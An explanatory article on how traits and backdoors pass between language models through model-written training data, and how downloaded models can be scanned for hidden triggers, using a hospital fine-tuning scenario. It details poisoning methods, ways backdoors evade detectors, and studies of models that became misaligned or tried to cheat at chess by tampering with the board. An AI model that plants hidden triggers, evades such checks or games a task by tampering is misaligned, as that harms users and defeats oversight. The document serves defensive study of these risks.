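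There is a general reason to expect this difference, however. A model is robust only if no small change to the input fools it, so fine-tuning can destroy the property by opening a single gap. An attacker needs only one weakness to survive. If five working prompts each had an independent 36% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one did would be about 89%. (Similar prompts would tend to fail together, which would lower the figure.)

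Freezing layers tends to preserve both the source's robustness and its weaknesses, so it is a good choice for a robust source but a poor one if the source has known weak spots. LoRA does not count as freezing here, because its added matrices still change the features. On models fine-tuned on one of the general instruction datasets, Tan and colleagues' stronger prompts succeeded as often with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, or slightly more often, by at most four percentage points.

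The hospital would have to measure robustness again after fine-tuning, and a weak attack could make the model look more robust than it is. When Shafahi and colleagues put five extra layers on top of an ordinary, non-robust source model, accuracy under their usual attack rose from zero to 6.6%. They suspected that the extra layers had kept the attack from getting a useful gradient. With an attack that avoids this problem, accuracy fell back to zero.

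## Traits passed on through data that another model wrote

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait. Suppose the hospital is short of training data. It fine-tunes Gemma, has that model write thousands of practice reports, deletes any that look wrong and trains a fresh copy of Gemma on the rest. The second model gets none of the first one's altered weights, but it could still inherit a fault, either from bad reports that the engineers overlooked or from reports with no visible connection to the fault.

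### Number sequences from a biased teacher

Researchers instructed a version of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't only numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never received the instruction about owls, but it became much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

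The result held for other animals and for trees. Students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), which summarises the version published in *Nature* that April. Students of a teacher with no favourite gave that answer 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone was not enough to produce the preference.

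Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers written by a misaligned teacher, after removing those with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another test, a teacher that had been trained on insecure code wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

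Two findings make it doubtful that the filters missed clues to the trait. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had language models search for the trait, but neither they nor the models could reliably find it. The stronger finding is that data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to a student based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained clues about owls that any model could learn from, Qwen2.5 should have learned the trait too. The exception among pairs of different models was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably trained from the same checkpoint.

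### Backdoors and cheating

A fondness for owls is harmless and easy to produce with a one-line instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could also inherit a backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on number sequences from that model that contained no names and no French.

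With one answer per question, the three students replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% by student), compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never replied in French to prompts with male names or no name. The backdoor also worked with names that the teachers had not been trained on, at a rate of 20.2%.

At each position, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. An engineer can obtain these probabilities from any open-weight teacher. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the numbers, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and French answers first appeared after about 3.4 million. The rate of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

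They also passed on a tendency to cheat. In the test, an agent played chess games that it could win only by tampering, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on numbers from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that did not cheat. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least half of them.

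The student's training method matters a great deal. In several earlier experiments, adapters weakened what a model inherited, but here they can strengthen it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. After full fine-tuning, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which has a rank of 1, it did so 87% of the time. (They tuned the step size for each method to give the strongest transfer, so these are close to worst cases.)

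Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the data contained 500,000 different sequences, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple change to the model, and that limits on training favour simple changes. If the hospital fully fine-tuned a trial model on a dataset and found nothing, the data might still affect a model trained with LoRA.

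### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. If J is the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its weights, the teacher's outputs change by Jδ. The student's weights have not changed yet, so Jδ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's.

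If training reduces the squared gap by gradient descent, the student's first step is proportional to

JᵀJδ.

Here Jᵀ, the transpose of J, converts a gap in the outputs into a change in the weights that would reduce it. The inner product of this step with δ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

δ · JᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖².

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it is never negative. J depends on the inputs, but the result holds for every J, so it doesn't matter whether the training data is about owls or numbers.

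Suppose a model has two weights and one output, the gradient of the output is J = (1, 2), and the teacher's weight change is δ = (0.1, 0). The output gap between teacher and student is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 = 0.1. The student's step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2), and its inner product with δ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.01, the square of the gap. With a step size of 0.2, the student moves by (0.02, 0.04), which changes its output by 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.1 and closes the gap. But it has made only a fifth of the teacher's change to the first weight, and it has changed the second weight, which the teacher did not. A student can therefore match its teacher's outputs perfectly on the training data and still acquire only part of what the teacher learned.

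If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and any small weight change with a positive inner product with δ also strengthens it.

The inner product can still be zero. If J were (0, 2), the teacher's change would not affect the output and the student would learn nothing. The theorem gives no guarantee if the student starts from different weights. Its sensitivity might then be (−1, 2), and the same gap of 0.1 would move it in the direction (−0.1, 0.2). The inner product of that direction with δ is −0.01, so the student would move away from the teacher.

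It also assumes that both δ and the student's step are small, and it covers only one step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the result does not guarantee that later steps will keep pointing the same way, but argues from experiments with a digit classifier that they do in practice. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also begins with one step and a shared starting point, then turns to the many steps of real training.

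Zhang and Chen (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026) tested how much depends on J. They poisoned a teacher, an image classifier, so that it confused trousers with sandals. They then trained a student, starting from the same clean model, only on the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. In a small, simple network, the student picked up about 41% of the teacher's tendency to confuse the two, but in convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, it picked up almost none. The simulated quantum networks that are the paper's main subject passed on 95%. The poison changed the convolutional networks in ways that hardly affected their outputs for digits. In a related experiment without poison, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared start, as one would expect from a theorem about small changes.

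### Models that start apart

The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient for a first step towards the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start is not necessary, although transfer between unrelated models had mostly failed, which had suggested that it was.

Tang and colleagues used several versions of Pythia-160M. Some started from the same random weights but were trained on the data in a different order, some had the same data order but different starting weights, and some shared neither. The researchers made teacher models favour a particular animal and trained students on number sequences from those teachers. They then measured how much more probability each student gave to that animal than a matched control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. They repeated this thousands of times with different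 training settings and did the same with versions of OLMo-1B.

The table shows the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain among only those students.

| Teacher and student | Share that beat every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
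| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, neither shared | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude runs in which the student did no better than the best control. For two Pythia models with nothing shared, that removes 81% of the students. The 0.8-point gain is therefore typical only of the most successful 19%, and the median across all runs would show no clear transfer. When both models are the same, hardly any runs are excluded, so 35.3 is close to the typical result. Comparing 35.3 with 0.8 therefore understates how much a shared model matters.

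The selection does not undermine the main claim. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, there would have been only a 5% chance of more than 586 unrelated Pythia students beating every control, but 5,010 did. Transfer between unrelated models is real but usually weak and unreliable, although the largest gain among the Pythia students was 61.1 points.

The theorem requires the student and teacher to start fine-tuning from the same weights, so only the two "same model" rows meet its condition. Two Pythia models that began pretraining from identical random weights have different weights when pretraining ends. Students in the second row still gained more than those in the fourth, which suggests that some useful similarity survives pretraining. Sharing initial weights gave no such advantage in OLMo, where students that shared their teacher's initial weights but not its training data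 gained a median of 2.1 points, slightly less than students that shared neither.

These are very small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability, though OLMo's barely changed. In larger models the evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues found none when a Qwen teacher trained to count letters wrote data for a Nemotron student. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, whereas a Qwen student of a similar teacher had improved from 27.3% to 59.8%.

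### Competing explanations

The theorem does not show what in the data carries the trait or how the student stores it. The main explanations address different parts of this process, so more than one may be right.

The simplest explanation for the transfer is that a biased teacher writes some numbers more often than others. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers across all its answers, which kept the frequencies the same, and transfer dropped sharply. Frequencies therefore seem to explain much of the effect in Pythia but rather little in more capable models.

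Simon Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions at which teachers with different biases would write different numbers. Hiding these positions from the student mostly removes the transfer, according to a summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). This helps locate the signal but doesn't explain how learning a few numbers makes the student like owls.

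Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activations. The researchers found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers the teacher wrote had almost no effect on students. When they undid the change along the corresponding vector in a trained student, more than half of the trait disappeared. Students also did not pick up a preference for the four animals whose vectors could not change the model's preference at all.

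This explanation is the most thoroughly tested, but it does not account for every result. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the letter-counting task and reached 48.8% accuracy, below the 59.8% of the best student. On texts with more occurrences of a letter than the teacher's training had included, the student's accuracy was 11.1% and the vector's was 0%. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the expected vector in students whose teacher had been biased with a vector, but not in students whose teacher had been given an instruction. This result contradicts Blank and colleagues more directly. Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that scales each weight's steps separately, but Tang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) all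 obtained transfer without one.

Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it writes numbers. In their account, an instruction about owls changes the numbers through accidental connections in the weights, and only a student with the same connections can associate the change with owls. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait.

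The connections are probably not entirely accidental, though, because teachers with similar traits write similar numbers to some extent, as Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. In their experiments, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald, and related colours, cities and animals formed clusters in all 30 set-ups they tried. Accidental connections are also a poor explanation for transfer between unrelated models, which do not share the same accidents. When teacher and student are the same model, accidental connections probably carry much of the signal, and a weaker part reflects what the words mean.

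In 75.3% of Zhao and Zhong's tests, which each compared 30 candidate traits, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still came first far more often than chance would predict, but a tester who checked the student only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related one. A student can also pick up the subject of a teacher's trait without the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that had been told to hate cats. These students named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. By contrast, students of teachers hostile to owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites.

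### Poison in ordinary answers

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden preference could pass through short answers to everyday instructions, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term, which are more common fine-tuning data than lists of numbers. The data favoured one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), and they removed open references to the target. The preference passed between model families in nearly all combinations. For example, GPT-4.1 picked it up from data written by Google's Gemma 3.

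The attack reportedly survived 11 defences applied to the data. The next table shows how often students named the target as their favourite after three of these defences, based on 50 questions each. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The "informed judge" was a language model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked.

| Student and target | Random tenth of data removed | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
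|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The first column is a control, although the paper counts it among the 11 defences. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the strongest defences marginal. That is fair for the judge but not for paraphrasing, which more than halved the rate in four of the eight cases. A classifier trained on examples of the poison also stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini completely. However, no defence worked against all four targets, and a real defender would not know the target or have labelled examples.

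The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers. It was unlikely to find more, because the experimenters had already used the same model to screen the data. A different judge might do better, but every answer in these datasets came from the biased teacher, so even a filter that removed several times as many would leave most of the poisoned answers in place.

The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned answers, not their number. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, a few hundred documents were enough. The attack is most dangerous when a single model writes most of the data, and an outsider who planted a handful of answers in a large dataset would probably achieve little.

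Draganov and colleagues also built a version in which a mention of Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism, and it too survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. Asking the finished models direct questions raised suspicion in every test of the version without a trigger, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on the version with a trigger.

Transfer between model families suggests that this data contains some meaning that different models can pick up. One answer the judge removed was a party checklist that included "bin liners", a British term. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, suspects that the filters missed associations of this kind, such as rain with London. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work supports this, and that both people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the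 data. Draganov and colleagues had not formally tested human readers. *Phantom Transfer* may therefore resemble the number experiments less than its results first suggest.

### Reading the data before training

Reading through number sequences won't reveal a hidden trait, because the signal has no meaning for a reader to find. In ordinary text, a careful reader may notice that a dataset as a whole favours Britain, but deleting the answers that favour it most may not make the dataset safe. The remaining answers can carry the same preference in amounts too small to notice in any one of them. A reader who finds such a pattern therefore has more reason to reject the whole dataset than to clean it.

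Conmy's experiments show that deleting the relevant examples can do little to stop a trait from being passed on, even when nobody planted it. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies well-documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general prompts, removed the answers that touched on such subjects (a classifier found only four), and trained a small Llama model on the rest. That model then denied about 35% of the facts in a set of test questions, up from about 1% before training. Because the two models came from different families, this was probably not the effect that Cloud and colleagues had found, and early follow-up work points to answers about politics in general as the cause.

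Adding data worked better than removing it. When Conmy included 660 questions on the censored subjects with answers from a more honest model, the rate fell to about 5%. The hospital could do the same for a known fault, but not for one that nobody had thought of. For example, if its teacher model was bad at recognising chronic bleeds, radiologists could label a few hundred such reports themselves.

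The Emory project was probably at little risk from hidden signals, because GPT-4o and Gemma do not share a base model and Gemma learned only from short labels. Even between copies of the same model, Dubiński and colleagues needed millions of number sequences to pass on a backdoor without the teacher's probabilities. GPT-4o's ordinary labelling errors, which people can find by reading the data, were much more likely to cause trouble.

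The risk is higher in the example at the start of this section, where one version of Gemma writes free text for another and the engineers use LoRA. The engineers could reduce this risk by having a model from a different family write the reports, or by using a teacher whose own training they trust. Either way, they need to know which model wrote the data, and they may not be able to tell from the data. ModSleuth's graphs suggest that such links between models are common and poorly recorded.

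If the data has already been used, the student's weights may be more informative than its training examples. Amjith and colleagues projected the changes in a student's weights from fine-tuning onto the model's vocabulary to see which words they promoted. This identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the numbers it had learned from. The method needs the base model for comparison, which the hospital would have if it had trained the student itself. The traits tested were simple ones that a single word can name, such as an animal or a colour. A tendency to overlook a certain kind of bleed might not show up so clearly.

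## Scanning a downloaded model for an undisclosed trigger

The hospital can't read the data used to train a model it has downloaded, but it can examine the weights, which must contain any backdoor. Testing every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a common size, allows about 16 billion two-token strings, and a trigger can be much longer. A scanner therefore needs a way to narrow the search.

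### Clues in poisoned models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that examines the model itself, relying on patterns the team noticed in models they had poisoned. The user needs the model's files but does not have to know the trigger or train anything.

Poisoned models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples they were trained on. If the input stops right after the chat-template marker that opens a user's message, the model writes the message itself, often using text it memorised in training. When researchers tried this on twelve poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that the models most often reproduced closely all contained the trigger.

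A trigger also changes how the model processes its input. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. When a question followed a trigger, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the question drew on them very little. The output moved away from the model's normal answer and usually became more predictable. Entropy measures this predictability. If pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token, the entropy is

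H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

A scanner can expose some backdoors without recovering the whole trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments.

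### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner prompts the model with the opening marker 510 times, changing the sampling settings to get varied outputs. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group, a technique borrowed from finding repeated patterns in DNA. It then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

Next, it places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

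L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD).

A measures how much attention goes from the prompt to the candidate, and E is mainly the entropy of the output. D is lower when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less probable. γ, δ and ζ are the weights of these parts. A real trigger should have a low total score, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

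The team tested two kinds of hidden behaviour. In the first, the model answered everything with the same hostile sentence, so the scanner asked 24 unrelated questions and checked whether the answers became nearly identical. In the second, the model wrote insecure code, so the scanner checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of programs with known kinds of vulnerability.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored models detected |
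|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to output a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of six trained to write insecure code. An earlier scanner, ICLScan, detected only 13 of 36 fixed-sentence models, even when the team gave it the exact sentence, while Microsoft's scanner detected 31 of the same 36.

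In three of the five fixed-sentence misses, the scanner selected part of the hidden sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the list of candidates never included the trigger.

The evidence is weaker for insecure code, where the output varies. The attention pattern was less distinct and the entropy fell less. The reconstructed triggers in the five detected models produced insecure code in 45% to 90% of tests, whereas nearly all those for the fixed sentence worked every time. One of the five reconstructed triggers was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. The paper counts this as a detection because the fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But a stray piece of code might also make a clean model write worse programs, and the paper reports no such test on clean models.

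On the fixed-sentence test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold on a harmless candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour also needs qualifying, because its final check and the weights in its score were different for each behaviour. The hospital would need its own check, such as whether a candidate string makes the model classify reports of bleeding as negative.

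### How much poison a model remembers

In each of Microsoft's two tasks, half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. An attacker may poison far less of the data, such as the 0.1% of tokens in Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

How intensively a model is trained on poisoned data also affects other detectors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that backdoors planted with either heavier or lighter training than usual were significantly harder to detect. A detector that scores well on a standard set of poisoned models may therefore not do as well against an attacker who trains differently.

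Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned their models by fine-tuning and do not report scanning them after further training on clean data. Memorised text tends to fade as training continues, so a derived model might leak less of the source model's poisoned data even if the backdoor still worked. The hospital therefore has reason to scan the source model before fine-tuning it. It should also scan the finished model, because some backdoors are absent until the user's fine-tuning completes them.

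The team says its scanner mainly addresses fixed triggers, not ones that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore fragments and close variants of its trigger. They also say methods for extracting memorised text are underdeveloped.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a backdoor triggered by a topic leaks in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to ignore the user's request and quote the villain of the Harry Potter books whenever the user sounded obsessed with the series. They then let the model write 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Searching these texts for recurring strings would therefore not have revealed the trigger.

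Haselhorst and colleagues tested a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner, using plain sampling, limiting each text to 30 tokens and skipping the later steps. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and this low share may explain the result as much as the use of a topic as the trigger, though an attacker can choose both.

### Comparing activations with a trusted model

One method looks for inputs that the suspect model processes unusually. It starts with a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

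For each new prompt x, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(hᵣ, hₛ)), summed over the layers,

where hᵣ and hₛ are the activations of the retrained anchor and the suspect. If the activations in one layer were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96, and the layer would add 0.04 to the score. Identical activations would add nothing.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about the books ranked first, even though they lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate it. In all eight backdoored models tested, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than chance would predict.

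Arbitrary strings are harder to find because they have no related topics. Two of the models had secret strings that made them answer any harmful request. The top groups for these models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and the like. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the strings.

The method ranks groups for a person to examine but does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a highest-ranked group, and the study does not measure how often an auditor would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

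Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The backdoor had worked every time, but after this extra training it worked in at most 48% of tests. In the most evasive version, prompts about the books fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

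### Reading the change in the weights

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a method that examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and lists on one page the tokens that the difference affects most. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and judges whether the fine-tuning did anything else that matters for security.

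The main backdoor made generated code send its requests to a different web host. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 models with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. It flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. Detection was also lower for other backdoors. It flagged 6 of 15 models whose code sent an additional request and none of the 12 whose code changed only one character of the address.

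It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These changed only the attention layers, while the most informative part of the page covers a different kind of layer.

Running the models gave better results. Bulut ran six example tasks, with their correct answers, through both the base and fine-tuned models, then listed the tokens that were at least twice as probable under the fine-tuned model. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. It wrongly flagged one of 160 clean models in the main group and one of 48 clean adapters.

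None of the example tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoors still slightly raised the probability of the attacker's host, even though the model would normally have written the right one. However, the example tasks were of the same general kind as those the attacker had poisoned. A hospital that compared two models on radiology reports might not notice a backdoor that affected only generated code. Most of the experiments used a model with just 270 million parameters, and Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

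### Why a trusted base model is hard to find

Both methods work on a stranger's fine-tuned model if the user has a clean copy of the model it came from. Suppose the hospital finds a version of Gemma on Hugging Face that a stranger has adapted to radiology. The hospital could use a lineage test to confirm that the model descends from Gemma, then compare it with Google's original.

But comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share. Write W for the clean part of the original weights, b for a backdoor in the original, and Δ for the stranger's changes. The difference between the two models is

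(W + b + Δ) − (W + b) = Δ,

so the backdoor cancels out. The same problem affects activation matching, because an anchor with the same backdoor would respond to the trigger in the same way as the suspect.

Using an anchor from another developer would reduce this risk but also weaken the signal. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models. Scores fell from roughly 0.75 with a Qwen anchor to between 0.39 and 0.48, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.28. Hardly any of the relevant groups remained in the top ten, where an auditor would start reading.

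Both methods require the hospital to know that some model related to its source model is clean. To establish that, it would need to know who trained the related model and on what data, which is the same provenance problem it has with the source model. Bulut's method also needs several dozen clean fine-tuned versions of the base model to show what normal changes look like. The hospital could make those itself, but only from a base model it already trusted.

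### Searching without a clean copy

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what a user can find without a trusted model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the user has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but does not know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor.

The best method inserted each of about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

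These results are better than a real user could expect, because the team added the trigger to an otherwise random list and inserted each token where the trigger was supposed to go. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would contain a given token about 9% of the time. A user with enough computing power could test the whole vocabulary, but not every possible longer string.

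Ranking first also didn't always set the trigger apart. In one model, 97% of random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour. In another, so many tokens worked better than the trigger that it ranked 345th. The paper's claim that this method finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is therefore too strong. Automated searches that used gradients to construct a trigger did worse, never recovering one and finding ordinary jailbreak prompts instead.

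Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that an unusually high susceptibility to jailbreaks is a warning sign. This sign is ambiguous because benign fine-tuning can also make a model easier to jailbreak, as it did with Gloaguen and colleagues' clean Llama model.

*ToxScreen* also gives some reason to think that a search may find topic triggers. One backdoor, trained to respond to various ways of referring to a particular American president, also responded to the names of other presidents in up to 97% of tests. Like the Harry Potter backdoor, it affected a wider range of inputs than the attacker intended, which gives a searcher more chances to find it.

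Working back from a hidden behaviour to the topic that triggers it has proved difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known hidden behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as a topic. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence and can run with or without a clean copy of the model. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A user could not have told the fifth model from the clean ones by its label.

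### Trying to switch the backdoor off

If the hospital couldn't find the trigger, it might still try to suppress the backdoor by adding a steering vector to the model's activations. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test of this method on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The steering vector came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, which Anthropic had developed to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

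Steering along that direction worked no better than steering along random ones, and no single setting disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction that helps detect a backdoor therefore may not control it. Harabor and colleagues got better results with a direction calculated from the trigger, but a user who knew the trigger could instead remove the backdoor by retraining. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage from steering to a model's written answers, so a hospital relying on such a benchmark might not notice that it had harmed its model.

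### What an alert means

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a website hosts 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It finds 9 of the 10 but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean models, so only 9 of about 109 alerts are real. In general, if π is the share of models with backdoors, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

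πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In this case, about 8% of alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would have to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Microsoft's team scanned 13.

False alarms matter less if the user can check them. Microsoft's scanner supplies a candidate trigger, which an engineer can try in a minute and which is much easier to act on than a high score with no explanation. If the trigger makes the model answer every question with the same hostile sentence, the alarm is almost certainly real.

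The hospital is scanning a single model and would probably get no alert. In the illustration, this would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But that figure depends on the scanner detecting 90% of the backdoors an attacker would use. If the attacker had chosen a kind that the scanner always misses, the chance would still be about 1 in 1,000 after a clean result.

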